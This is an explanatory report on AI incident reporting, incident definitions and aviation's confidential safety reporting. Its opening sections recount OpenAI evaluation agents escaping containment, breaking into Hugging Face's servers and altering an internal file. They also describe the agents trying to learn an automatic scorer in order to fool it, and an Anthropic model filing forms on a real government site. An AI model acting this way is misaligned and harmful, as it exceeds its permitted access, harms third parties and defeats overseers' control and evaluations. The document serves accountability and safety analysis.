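# AI incident reporting, incident response and the disclosure of AI vulnerabilities

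## How an AI incident unfolds, with one example from 2026

AI incident reporting is the practice of recording events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, and passing that record to people who can act on it. Incident response means stopping the harm and repairing the damage. Vulnerability disclosure means telling a system's makers about its weaknesses, ideally before anyone exploits them. All three use methods developed over decades in older fields such as aviation, medicine and computer security. The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some AI developers to report serious events. The first large test of such rules came in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

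### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish and download AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. One was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities, according to its technical report of 26 August.

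The models were running as AI agents, which are models connected to tools that let them take a long series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. In this case, each agent could operate a computer. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the open internet, but they got out of their test environment.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the live systems that run its service. They ran code on 41 of its server processes, gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. It covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test.

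Hugging Face caught the intrusion that same week and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know which model had powered the agents or who they belonged to.

OpenAI learned of the breach from that post. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about odd activity inside its research systems, but nobody yet connected it to the breach. The next day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. OpenAI told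 Hugging Face that day that its models were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

In its public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The August chronology supports this only for OpenAI's own network, where the team used its own tools to discover that agents were misbehaving. By then, the intrusion at Hugging Face had been over for six days, and Hugging Face had detected it, stopped it and published an account of it. Even without that account, the stolen credentials would probably have led OpenAI to Hugging Face, but only after the damage was done.

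OpenAI also had earlier chances to act. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced a monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July alarm did not know about the messages colleagues had noticed in May. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

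OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine how the models had behaved. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood, whose three investigators had spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, published 91 pages of their own. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, so the outside investigation stops before OpenAI's alert and its conversations with Hugging Face. The public record of the week in which OpenAI worked out what had happened is essentially what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European think tank cep, applies this point to the whole incident and calls companies'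 willingness to disclose "a weak foundation for a security regime".

### Incidents, near misses and flaws

In the simplest sense, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure leads to harm. The break-in at Hugging Face was an incident because the company lost control of servers, credentials and private code.

A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. The same agents caused one inside OpenAI. Starting on 9 July, they replaced a trusted file in the company's systems with a version they had altered. Any test machine that loaded the file would have run the agents' code. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

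A flaw is any reproducible feature of an AI system that can produce unsafe, insecure or unintended behaviour, even if it never does. A flaw that an attacker can exploit is a vulnerability. Ordinary software has vulnerabilities too, and the agents found several in a product of the software company JFrog that OpenAI used in its research environment. OpenAI reported one to JFrog on 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face began. By the end of the month, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted, JFrog had credited OpenAI in its release notes with eight entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The models' readiness to exceed their permitted limits when a task looked impossible is also a flaw, and it is much harder to patch.

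Some events are hard to classify as incidents or near misses. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The model acted on a real government service, but it is hard to say who was harmed, so the classification depends on how broadly one defines harm.

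### The stages of the process and the people involved

A written report is one step in a longer process, and any step can fail. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that current rules do not reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or used to make other systems safer. The table divides the process into seven stages and shows who carried out each one in July and August 2026.

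| Stage | What it involves | Who did it in the Hugging Face case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Noticing that something is wrong | Hugging Face, with monitoring that used language models to sort security signals; later OpenAI, through its alert of 19 July |
| Contain | Stopping the activity and limiting the damage | Hugging Face removed the intruder and replaced credentials; OpenAI began halting the test on 19 July and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July |
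| Notify | Telling those affected | Hugging Face advised its users to change their access tokens; OpenAI told Hugging Face, and then the owners of other services on which agents had used exposed accounts |
| Report | Telling the authorities | Hugging Face went to law enforcement; OpenAI notified EU authorities |
| Investigate | Reconstructing events and finding causes | Both companies, with outside security specialists; METR and Redwood Research |
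| Fix | Removing the causes | Hugging Face closed the routes into its systems; JFrog patched its software; OpenAI began rewriting its rules for escalating alarms |
| Share | Publishing what others can use | Hugging Face on 16 and 28 July; OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research on 26 August |

In practice, the stages don't always happen in order. Each company went through its own sequence, and Hugging Face had already published its first account when OpenAI's alert went off. A company can also complete some stages but miss the most important one, understanding what happened. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI detected a problem, contained it, fixed a weakness and told the vendor, but it did not yet understand why its agents were attacking the service or what they had been using it for. It restarted the evaluations within two days.

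OpenAI was both the developer, which builds the AI system, and the deployer, which puts it to use. It was running its own models on its own machines, so it had the models and the logs and could switch everything off. When a hospital or a bank uses a supplier's model, those things are split between the two organizations. The deployer's staff are likely to see a failure first, while the supplier knows most about the model.

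Hugging Face, the affected third party, had no part in the test and no warning of it. It had detailed records of what the intruder did on its servers but could not identify the intruder from them. OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know there was a victim. The two companies identified the source only by comparing credentials, account names and server names, which is a practical reason to put victims and developers in touch early.

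The law firm HSF Kramer points out that an organisation breached by an AI agent can owe the same notices under data protection and cybersecurity law as after any other breach, while the EU's AI Act places a separate reporting duty on the model's provider. Several deadlines can therefore run at once, for different companies and with different authorities. In this case, GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU, but a California official quoted by Mission Local said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report there.

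OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to act as independent investigators and supplied the material they examined. They had unusual access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, but a company can end such access whenever it wants.

Outside researchers can discover an incident even without an invitation or access. In a separate case, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. Outside researchers found the activity, which neither OpenAI nor the EU's AI Office had spotted, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. GovAI observes that the public has learned of the recent cases from independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that chose to disclose them, whether as developers or as victims. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decide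 how, when and what to report.

### What a report is for

Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. That is surely right about the basic facts of an event, but people read incident reports for different reasons, and a report that serves one reader well can be close to useless to another.

Reports meant as warnings have to come out quickly and tell readers what to look for and what to do. They can leave out who was at fault, and they can be wrong about motives. Hugging Face's post of 16 July did not identify the attacker, but it gave users a concrete step to take. On 27 July, while technical details were still coming out, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) offered guidance to security chiefs whose companies run AI agents. Warnings also prompt others to check their own records. Matias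 and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after the July disclosures developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

Accountability requires complete, unaltered records. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve everything it held on the breach, according to Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). California sued in November, and LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports the state attorney general's claim that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the hack. HSF Kramer expects such disputes to depend on which safeguards were in place and why. A court examining the 27 June decision to let the evaluation continue will want to know who gave the advice, under what instructions, and who had the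 authority to overrule it. OpenAI's public report does not give these details, which security teams elsewhere don't need in order to learn that such an alert deserves more attention.

Finding causes takes longer and needs the most technical material, including the agents' transcripts, the test's set-up and details of how the models were trained. Early explanations tend to change. On 21 July OpenAI said that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. In August, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This correction matters much more to people designing future tests than to Hugging Face users changing their passwords. The August reports still left gaps, and Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on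 Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents.

To tell whether a type of failure is becoming more common, an analyst needs only a few facts about each case, but they must be the same facts, in the same categories, with one record per event. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that lists this case at least three times. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated 20 July, when the attacker was still unknown. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated the day of OpenAI's admission. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) followed a week later and added four more affected platforms. Each entry reflects what people knew at the time, which is useful to someone following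 the story, but an analyst who counted entries would find three breaches of Hugging Face in nine days instead of one.

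## What counts as an AI incident

Organisations differ on which events count as AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025, and governments have since added new categories. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts in London, who identified three points on which definitions differ. These are whether to include near misses, whether to include deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed, and whether to include slow, widespread effects such as job losses as well as distinct events.

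### The main definitions

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that editors compile from press reports, court filings and other open sources. An incident in the database is an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a part. The editors don't rule on whether the allegations are true.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) does not require the AI system to be the only cause of a harm, but the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. A near harm is an event that could readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not intervened. For example, a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked.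 Dangers that have not yet led to an event go into a separate category called "issues".

The OECD's definition of an AI incident requires actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, and property includes money and an organisation's reputation. An event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not, such as a near miss, is an AI hazard. A serious AI incident involves death or comparably grave harm.

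AIAAIC, a public repository of AI and algorithmic "incidents and controversies", unusually requires an event to become public to count as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition as a sudden event that takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" and causes or could cause harm. The version in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) does not mention harm.

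The EU AI Act does not define "incident" at all. Its Article 3(49) defines only a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
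- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) narrows the fundamental rights category, which is the only one without the word "serious". Under the draft, providers would report only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale.

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, defines a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues set out its four limbs:

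- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

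New York has adopted the same definition. An earlier version of its law defined safety incidents in terms of "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. That version also covered some events that only raised the risk of such harm.

In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, introduced a category of incident that does not depend on harm. Their voluntary guide, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), uses "SI" (super intelligence) for what is usually called AI. Under the guide, a control incident happens when an agent undermines the limits its operator set by doing something significant and "uninstructed", whether or not anyone outside is affected. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

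| Definition | Is actual harm necessary? | Does it cover near misses? | Does it cover models still being tested? | What link to AI is necessary? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database: incident | No | Yes, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Usually only if the effects reach beyond the test | AI contributed, and the harm probably would not have happened without it |
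| OECD: incident and serious incident | Yes | No | Yes | Direct or indirect cause |
| OECD: hazard | No | Yes | Yes | AI could plausibly cause harm |
| AIAAIC: incident | No, in the version with a harm condition | Yes, if they become public | No stated limit | No stated causal test |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Yes, or a breach of rights obligations | No | The definition has no stage limit, but the main reporting duty covers systems on the EU market | Direct or indirect cause |
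| California: critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | Only deception that raises catastrophic risk | Yes, except for deception in a test designed to provoke it | Varies; for stolen weights, the model need not have acted |
| US agencies: control incident | No | As a separate category, the control near-miss | Yes, explicitly | An AI agent must be the source, acting without instruction |

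### One hospital error under each definition

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to rank emergency patients by urgency. The model places a seriously ill patient too low, but a nurse notices and moves the patient up before any harm is done.

For the AI Incident Database, the answer depends on the nurse's role. Atherton and McGregor count human operators and workflows as possible parts of an AI system. If the hospital designed its process so that a nurse checks every ranking, the nurse is arguably a built-in safeguard, and the event is probably not a near harm. If the nurse happened to walk past and recognised the symptoms, it probably is one. This is awkward because the patient is in equal danger either way, and outsiders may not know whether the check was planned.

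Under the OECD's definitions, the event is a hazard. AIAAIC would count it only if it became public, and even then a quiet correction hardly looks like a disruption or a crisis. The European Commission's draft lists misclassification as an example of an incident or malfunction, but a serious incident must also have one of the four outcomes. The event could meet that requirement if the nurse caught the error too late to prevent a longer hospital stay, which the draft counts as serious harm to health. California's definition does not apply, and the event is not a control incident because the model was doing its assigned task, though badly.

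If nobody catches the error and the patient dies, the OECD counts the event as a serious AI incident. It qualifies for the AI Incident Database if a public source documents it, and for AIAAIC once it becomes public. It also fits the EU definition. The Commission's draft gives almost the same example, in which a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.

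Investigators would still have to show that a correct ranking would probably have saved the patient, which is hard when the patient was already very ill. The draft also excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use, so the supplier might argue that the hospital used the model on patients it was not meant for.

Even a clear case might not require a report under the AI Act. If the model is a medical device, or a safety component of one, the draft requires notification under Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. The death would still meet the definition of a serious incident, but medical device law would govern the reporting.

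The death would not be a critical safety incident in California just because the model made a mistake. A hospital's ranking model is unlikely to be a frontier model. A wrong ranking is also not a loss of control, so the death would not be a control incident either. The Anthropic model that filed incomplete visa applications on a real government website probably did cause a control incident, although nobody was clearly harmed.

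Finally, suppose the model was still in a trial. If it ran in the background and staff never saw its rankings, the AI Incident Database would normally exclude the error because it stayed within testing. If staff acted on the rankings and the patient died, the database could include it. The death would also be a serious incident under the OECD's definition, which covers harm during development. Article 73 of the EU AI Act places its main reporting duty on providers of high-risk systems already on the EU market, so a trial before that point falls outside this duty. However, Article 60 separately requires reports of serious incidents in some real-world tests.

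The federal definition explicitly covers development and evaluation, but it still requires an action the model was not instructed to take. If the trial model had overwritten the nurse's correction in the hospital's records, violating the limits set for it, that could be a control incident even if another nurse immediately restored the correction.

### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

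In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. The standard US definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that actually or imminently jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, as well as violations of security policy.

The July break-in was both a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, whose servers and credentials were the target, and a control incident for OpenAI, whose own agents had gone beyond their limits. The altered file inside OpenAI's systems, which no test machine is known to have loaded, is a near miss if an incident requires harm. Under the federal definition, it looks like a full control incident, because the agents had already tampered with the company's systems without instruction.

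Some control incidents involve no hacking. NIST, NSA and CISA give the examples of an agent that moves physical machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorisation. Some attacks that involve AI are not control incidents, because somebody told the agent what to do, as when a criminal orders an agent to break into a bank. The agencies say the same of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that an agent reads. The AI Incident Database could include all of these events if they caused harm.

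The distinction affects the response because a security team usually starts by looking for an intruder, whereas in a control incident the operator may have to stop its own agent and work out what it was trying to do. NIST's *AI Incident Management* sets out separate plans for work on attacks against AI and on AI misuse or malfunction. The second category is broader than control incidents because it includes misuse, in which the AI is usually following an instruction.

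It can be hard for outsiders to verify that an AI's action was "uninstructed". OpenAI had asked its agents to exploit software within a test, and they exploited software outside it. Judging where the permitted task ended would require the exact instructions, which OpenAI left out of its August report.

### When an incident begins and ends

People who agree that something was an incident can still disagree about its boundaries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process. It is also unclear when the incident ended, because many children went into foster care and the harm to families continued long after the accusations.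 An editor could create one record for the scandal or one for every family.

The Hugging Face case has the same problem on a smaller scale. It could start in late May, when OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet without permission, or on 9 July, when Hugging Face's reconstruction begins. It could end on 13 July, when the intrusion stopped, or on 25 July, by which time OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model.

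Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event, or of the first known harm in a continuing episode. If neither is available, editors can use the date of a lawsuit, the first public report or, as a last resort, an article's publication. This keeps the archive usable, but a chart of incidents by month may partly show when journalists or lawyers noticed them. Sidhu and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in a European Commission reporting template, which includes an end date without specifying whether it is the day the system was fixed or the day the harm stopped.

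### One incident or thousands

Suppose a single fault makes a chatbot give dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000 conversations. If the chatbot has ten million conversations a day, it gives 100 dangerous answers a day. An engineer looking for the cause would treat these as one problem, but a health authority estimating the damage would need to know how many people followed the advice and what happened to them. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, an answer that nobody relied on would usually not count as an incident.

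In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced the "variant", a further incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harms as one already recorded. If a facial recognition system at a checkpoint repeatedly misidentified people, for example, writing a full record for every mistake would overwhelm the editors. Each variant instead gets a number under the original incident, so AIID:500.12 would be the twelfth variant of incident 500.

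This seems the best answer to the chatbot question, as long as people record the variants. One parent record then identifies the fault, and the numbered events show how often it caused harm. This approach works less well when nobody knows which model was involved, in which case Atherton and McGregor usually recommend linking the records as related incidents.

Whether events are counted separately or together can also affect legal duties. The Commission's draft would require providers to report rights breaches only when they are large in scale. If a recruitment system rejects 5,000 applicants because of their ethnicity, the rejections would be a serious incident when counted together but might not be reportable when counted separately. Perset and Aranda included "series of events" in the OECD's definition partly because small incidents can add up to a serious one.

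Incidents can also be miscounted when several news stories cover the same event. The AI Incident Database keeps reports separate from incidents, so it normally adds a second article or a later lawsuit to the existing record. In 2024 it had more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, so counting reports would have given a total about four times too high. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that matches new reports to existing incidents, which would help editors keep up.

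The OECD's monitor mistakenly split the Hugging Face breach across several entries and combined separate events in another. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* covers separate events involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, which a simple count could treat as one incident.

Some double counting is deliberate. Atherton and McGregor allow one record for a disinformation campaign and another for a notable deepfake within it, because readers may want to find either. Researchers who want a total have to choose whether to count whole campaigns or the individual incidents within them.

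Harm spread thinly across a population is even harder to classify. Paeth and colleagues discuss a report that YouTube's recommendations showed more election fraud content to people who already doubted the result. Identifying one viewer who was harmed is difficult, even if the effect on society was real. The database's 2026 guide generally treats studies as issues rather than incidents when they find only a pattern and no identifiable events.

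### Sorting incidents by cause and harm

Some taxonomies classify recorded events by cause. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, or GMF, records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure led to the harm. Each label is marked "known" or "potential", which is useful when the only evidence is a newspaper article. The causal taxonomy from MIT's AI Risk Repository records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

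Other taxonomies describe harm. The framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harms, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible ones that people usually cannot observe directly. It also distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that might happen. MIT's domain taxonomy has seven areas and 24 subdivisions.

The patient's death fits all of these schemes, because each describes a different aspect of it. In GMF, the system's goal is ranking patients and the failure might be unrepresentative training data, which is marked "potential" until someone investigates. In CSET's framework, the death is a tangible harm to health. In MIT's taxonomies, it is an unintended failure after deployment, probably caused by a lack of capability.

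The GMF taxonomy is a poor fit for a deepfake scam in which the software worked as intended and the person using it meant to cause harm. Paeth and colleagues found that CSET's annotators sometimes classified the same case differently, even after the team improved its instructions.

A large dataset can still give a rough picture of the types of incidents that occur. *RiskNet* (2026), which classifies incidents from news reports, put 19.8% under lack of capability or robustness and 18.2% under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. These are shares of the incidents covered in the news, so they do not measure how common each type of failure is.

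### Why inconsistent definitions do more damage

Sidhu and colleagues argue that having several taxonomies can be useful, but that inconsistent definitions cause friction because definitions determine legal obligations. Differences in categorisation are also easier to fix later, since researchers can go back to the record and relabel the incident, whereas an event that a definition excludes may have no record.

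OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach, while a California official said the event did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The wording of California's SB 53 makes that result unsurprising. With no reported deaths or injuries, the state would have needed to find either harm from a catastrophic risk or deception that materially increased one. A company following both sets of rules has to assess the same facts twice, and one authority may never receive a report that another considers important.

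Mixing definitions of an incident also makes statistics less reliable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) built an incident index from harms in the AI Incident Database, companies' reports of misuse they had blocked, and lawsuits alleging harm. It found that AI use was growing much faster than incidents, a result that held up under extensive checks. But the paper calls the index "a very noisy signal" of how often AI goes wrong or nearly does. A company that gets better at blocking misuse could add entries to the index while making its product safer.

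Aviation and the OECD use the word "incident" differently. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* explains that in aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", but it becomes an "accident" if it burns someone. The OECD uses "incident" only when there is harm. Someone comparing aviation and AI incident totals could therefore be comparing close calls with harmful AI events.

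Organisations can still use different thresholds. There is good reason for a law that penalises companies for failing to report to be narrower than a public archive. The Future Society recommends a broad shared definition, with compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses. For that to work, each record would need to show separately whether harm occurred, whether it nearly occurred and whether an AI agent exceeded its limits. Current standards work is narrower. NIST describes ISO/IEC 25870, which covers the data that AI incident reports should contain, as limited to harm-related incidents, so a control incident that harmed nobody would fall outside it.

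## Confidential reporting and independent investigation in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear power have collected reports of failures for decades, and people designing rules for AI often study their methods. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended adverse event reporting for AI, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) looks to aviation safety reporting for lessons. Both industries have several reporting channels with different rules, because a pilot who admits a small mistake needs different treatment from an airline that has lost an aircraft.

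### Why US pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. A controller cleared the Boeing 727 for its approach when it was 44 miles away. The captain said "eighteen hundred is the bottom", and the crew descended to 1,800 feet over ground where the safe minimum was 3,400. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported in *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974* (1975) that all 92 people aboard died.

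*Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, explains the misunderstanding. The pilots expected the controller to give them any altitude limit they needed, but the controller considered them responsible for staying clear of the ground. During the descent the captain noticed the 3,400-foot figure on the chart, but the crew decided that their clearance overrode it.

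Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The airline, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies as United, warned its own pilots. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed to pass such warnings to pilots at other companies. The NTSB also found that the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers were misinterpreting air traffic terms.

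The FAA set up its own reporting programme in spring 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so reporting a mistake to it looked unwise. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, adds that pilots believed the agency had manipulated or left out data they had contributed to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive reports.

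NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, was already studying human error in aviation and had no power to punish anyone. It agreed to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA would pay for. The system opened on 15 April 1976.

### What happens to a report

Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else can report a mistake or a hazard. Two analysts read each report within five working days and look first for urgent dangers. The analysts are experienced aviation workers, many of them retired, and NASA bars them from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time. They can telephone the person who filed the report if something is unclear.

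Each NASA report form has an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts also remove names and other identifying details from the text, since an unusual aircraft at a small airport on a known date might be enough to identify a crew. According to NASA (2021), analysts do this case by case because they must protect the reporter and others without removing the safety lesson.

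The analysts combine reports of the same event into one record, which avoids the double counting found in some AI incident databases. They then select the most useful records for a public database, and NASA destroys the original reports. NASA does not investigate the reports, and removing the names makes it hard for anyone else to check them or ask the reporter further questions.

The promise of confidentiality has two exceptions. NASA passes reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, without removing the names. For all other reports, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that the FAA will not ask NASA for identities and that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

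### The waiver of penalties

Confidentiality does not help a pilot whose mistake also appeared on a controller's radar. The FAA therefore offers a second protection. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and make a formal finding, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person lacked the necessary qualifications or competence
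- the FAA has not found the person in violation of aviation rules in the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it

One report in NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) shows the kind of admission this encourages. A search and rescue team demonstrated a large drone at a conference. The pilot later reread the team's flight permit and realised that it covered only their own county. Nothing had gone wrong and apparently nobody had complained, but the pilot reported the flight as illegal. The receipt from NASA would help if the FAA later heard about the flight. This protection is limited, because a finding of violation would make the pilot ineligible for it for the next five years.

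Originally, one person's report extended the waiver to everyone involved in the event. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. Bond said it had blocked 116 enforcement cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA in time. The two sides compromised, and the waiver now protects only the person who files.

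Some evidence suggests that protection affects reporting. Eisenbraun describes an FAA scheme for near misses that ran from 1968 to 1971. The agency withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the scheme closed. But reports to ASRS did not fall in this way after its waiver was narrowed in 1979. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* records growth from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000. Full immunity for everyone was evidently unnecessary, though the change may itself have added reports because, as Eisenbraun predicted, it gave each member of a crew a reason to file separately.

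### Alerts and report volumes

When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can fix it, but it cannot order anyone to act. It sends alert bulletins about urgent problems and "For Your Information" notices about lesser ones. Staff also discuss some of these problems with the FAA in a monthly call.

Many of the fixes are small. After a 2023 notice about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. Eisenbraun gives a more alarming example from Las Vegas, in which a controller told a pilot flying at night to descend to 3,500 feet in an area with a safe minimum of 4,800. The report was the second of its kind, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures.

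Other hazards remain. In NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), a controller describes a private aircraft crossing the path of a jet on its way into Teterboro, near New York, and writes that colleagues "have been screaming about this for years".

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. It received 11,992 reports in June 2026. Most reports no longer come directly from individuals. NASA's *Supporting Statement* expected about 126,000 reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100 from their own reporting programmes. The FAA encourages such programmes, and its *AC 120-66C* (2020) sets out a policy of not punishing companies that find, disclose and promptly correct their own violations. Processing ASRS reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

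Alerts have not grown in proportion to reports. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, 1,464 reports led to 130 alerts in the system's first quarter, about one for every 11 reports. From 2014 to 2023, NASA issued one for roughly every 600. NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026) counted 9,881 reports in April 2026, when NASA issued 52 alerts. In June there were about 2,000 more reports but only 35 alerts. This could mean that the easiest hazards have been eliminated, that airlines forward many routine reports, or that NASA has become more selective. Whatever the reason, the number of reports is a poor measure of how much a system achieves.

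### Investigating accidents without assigning blame

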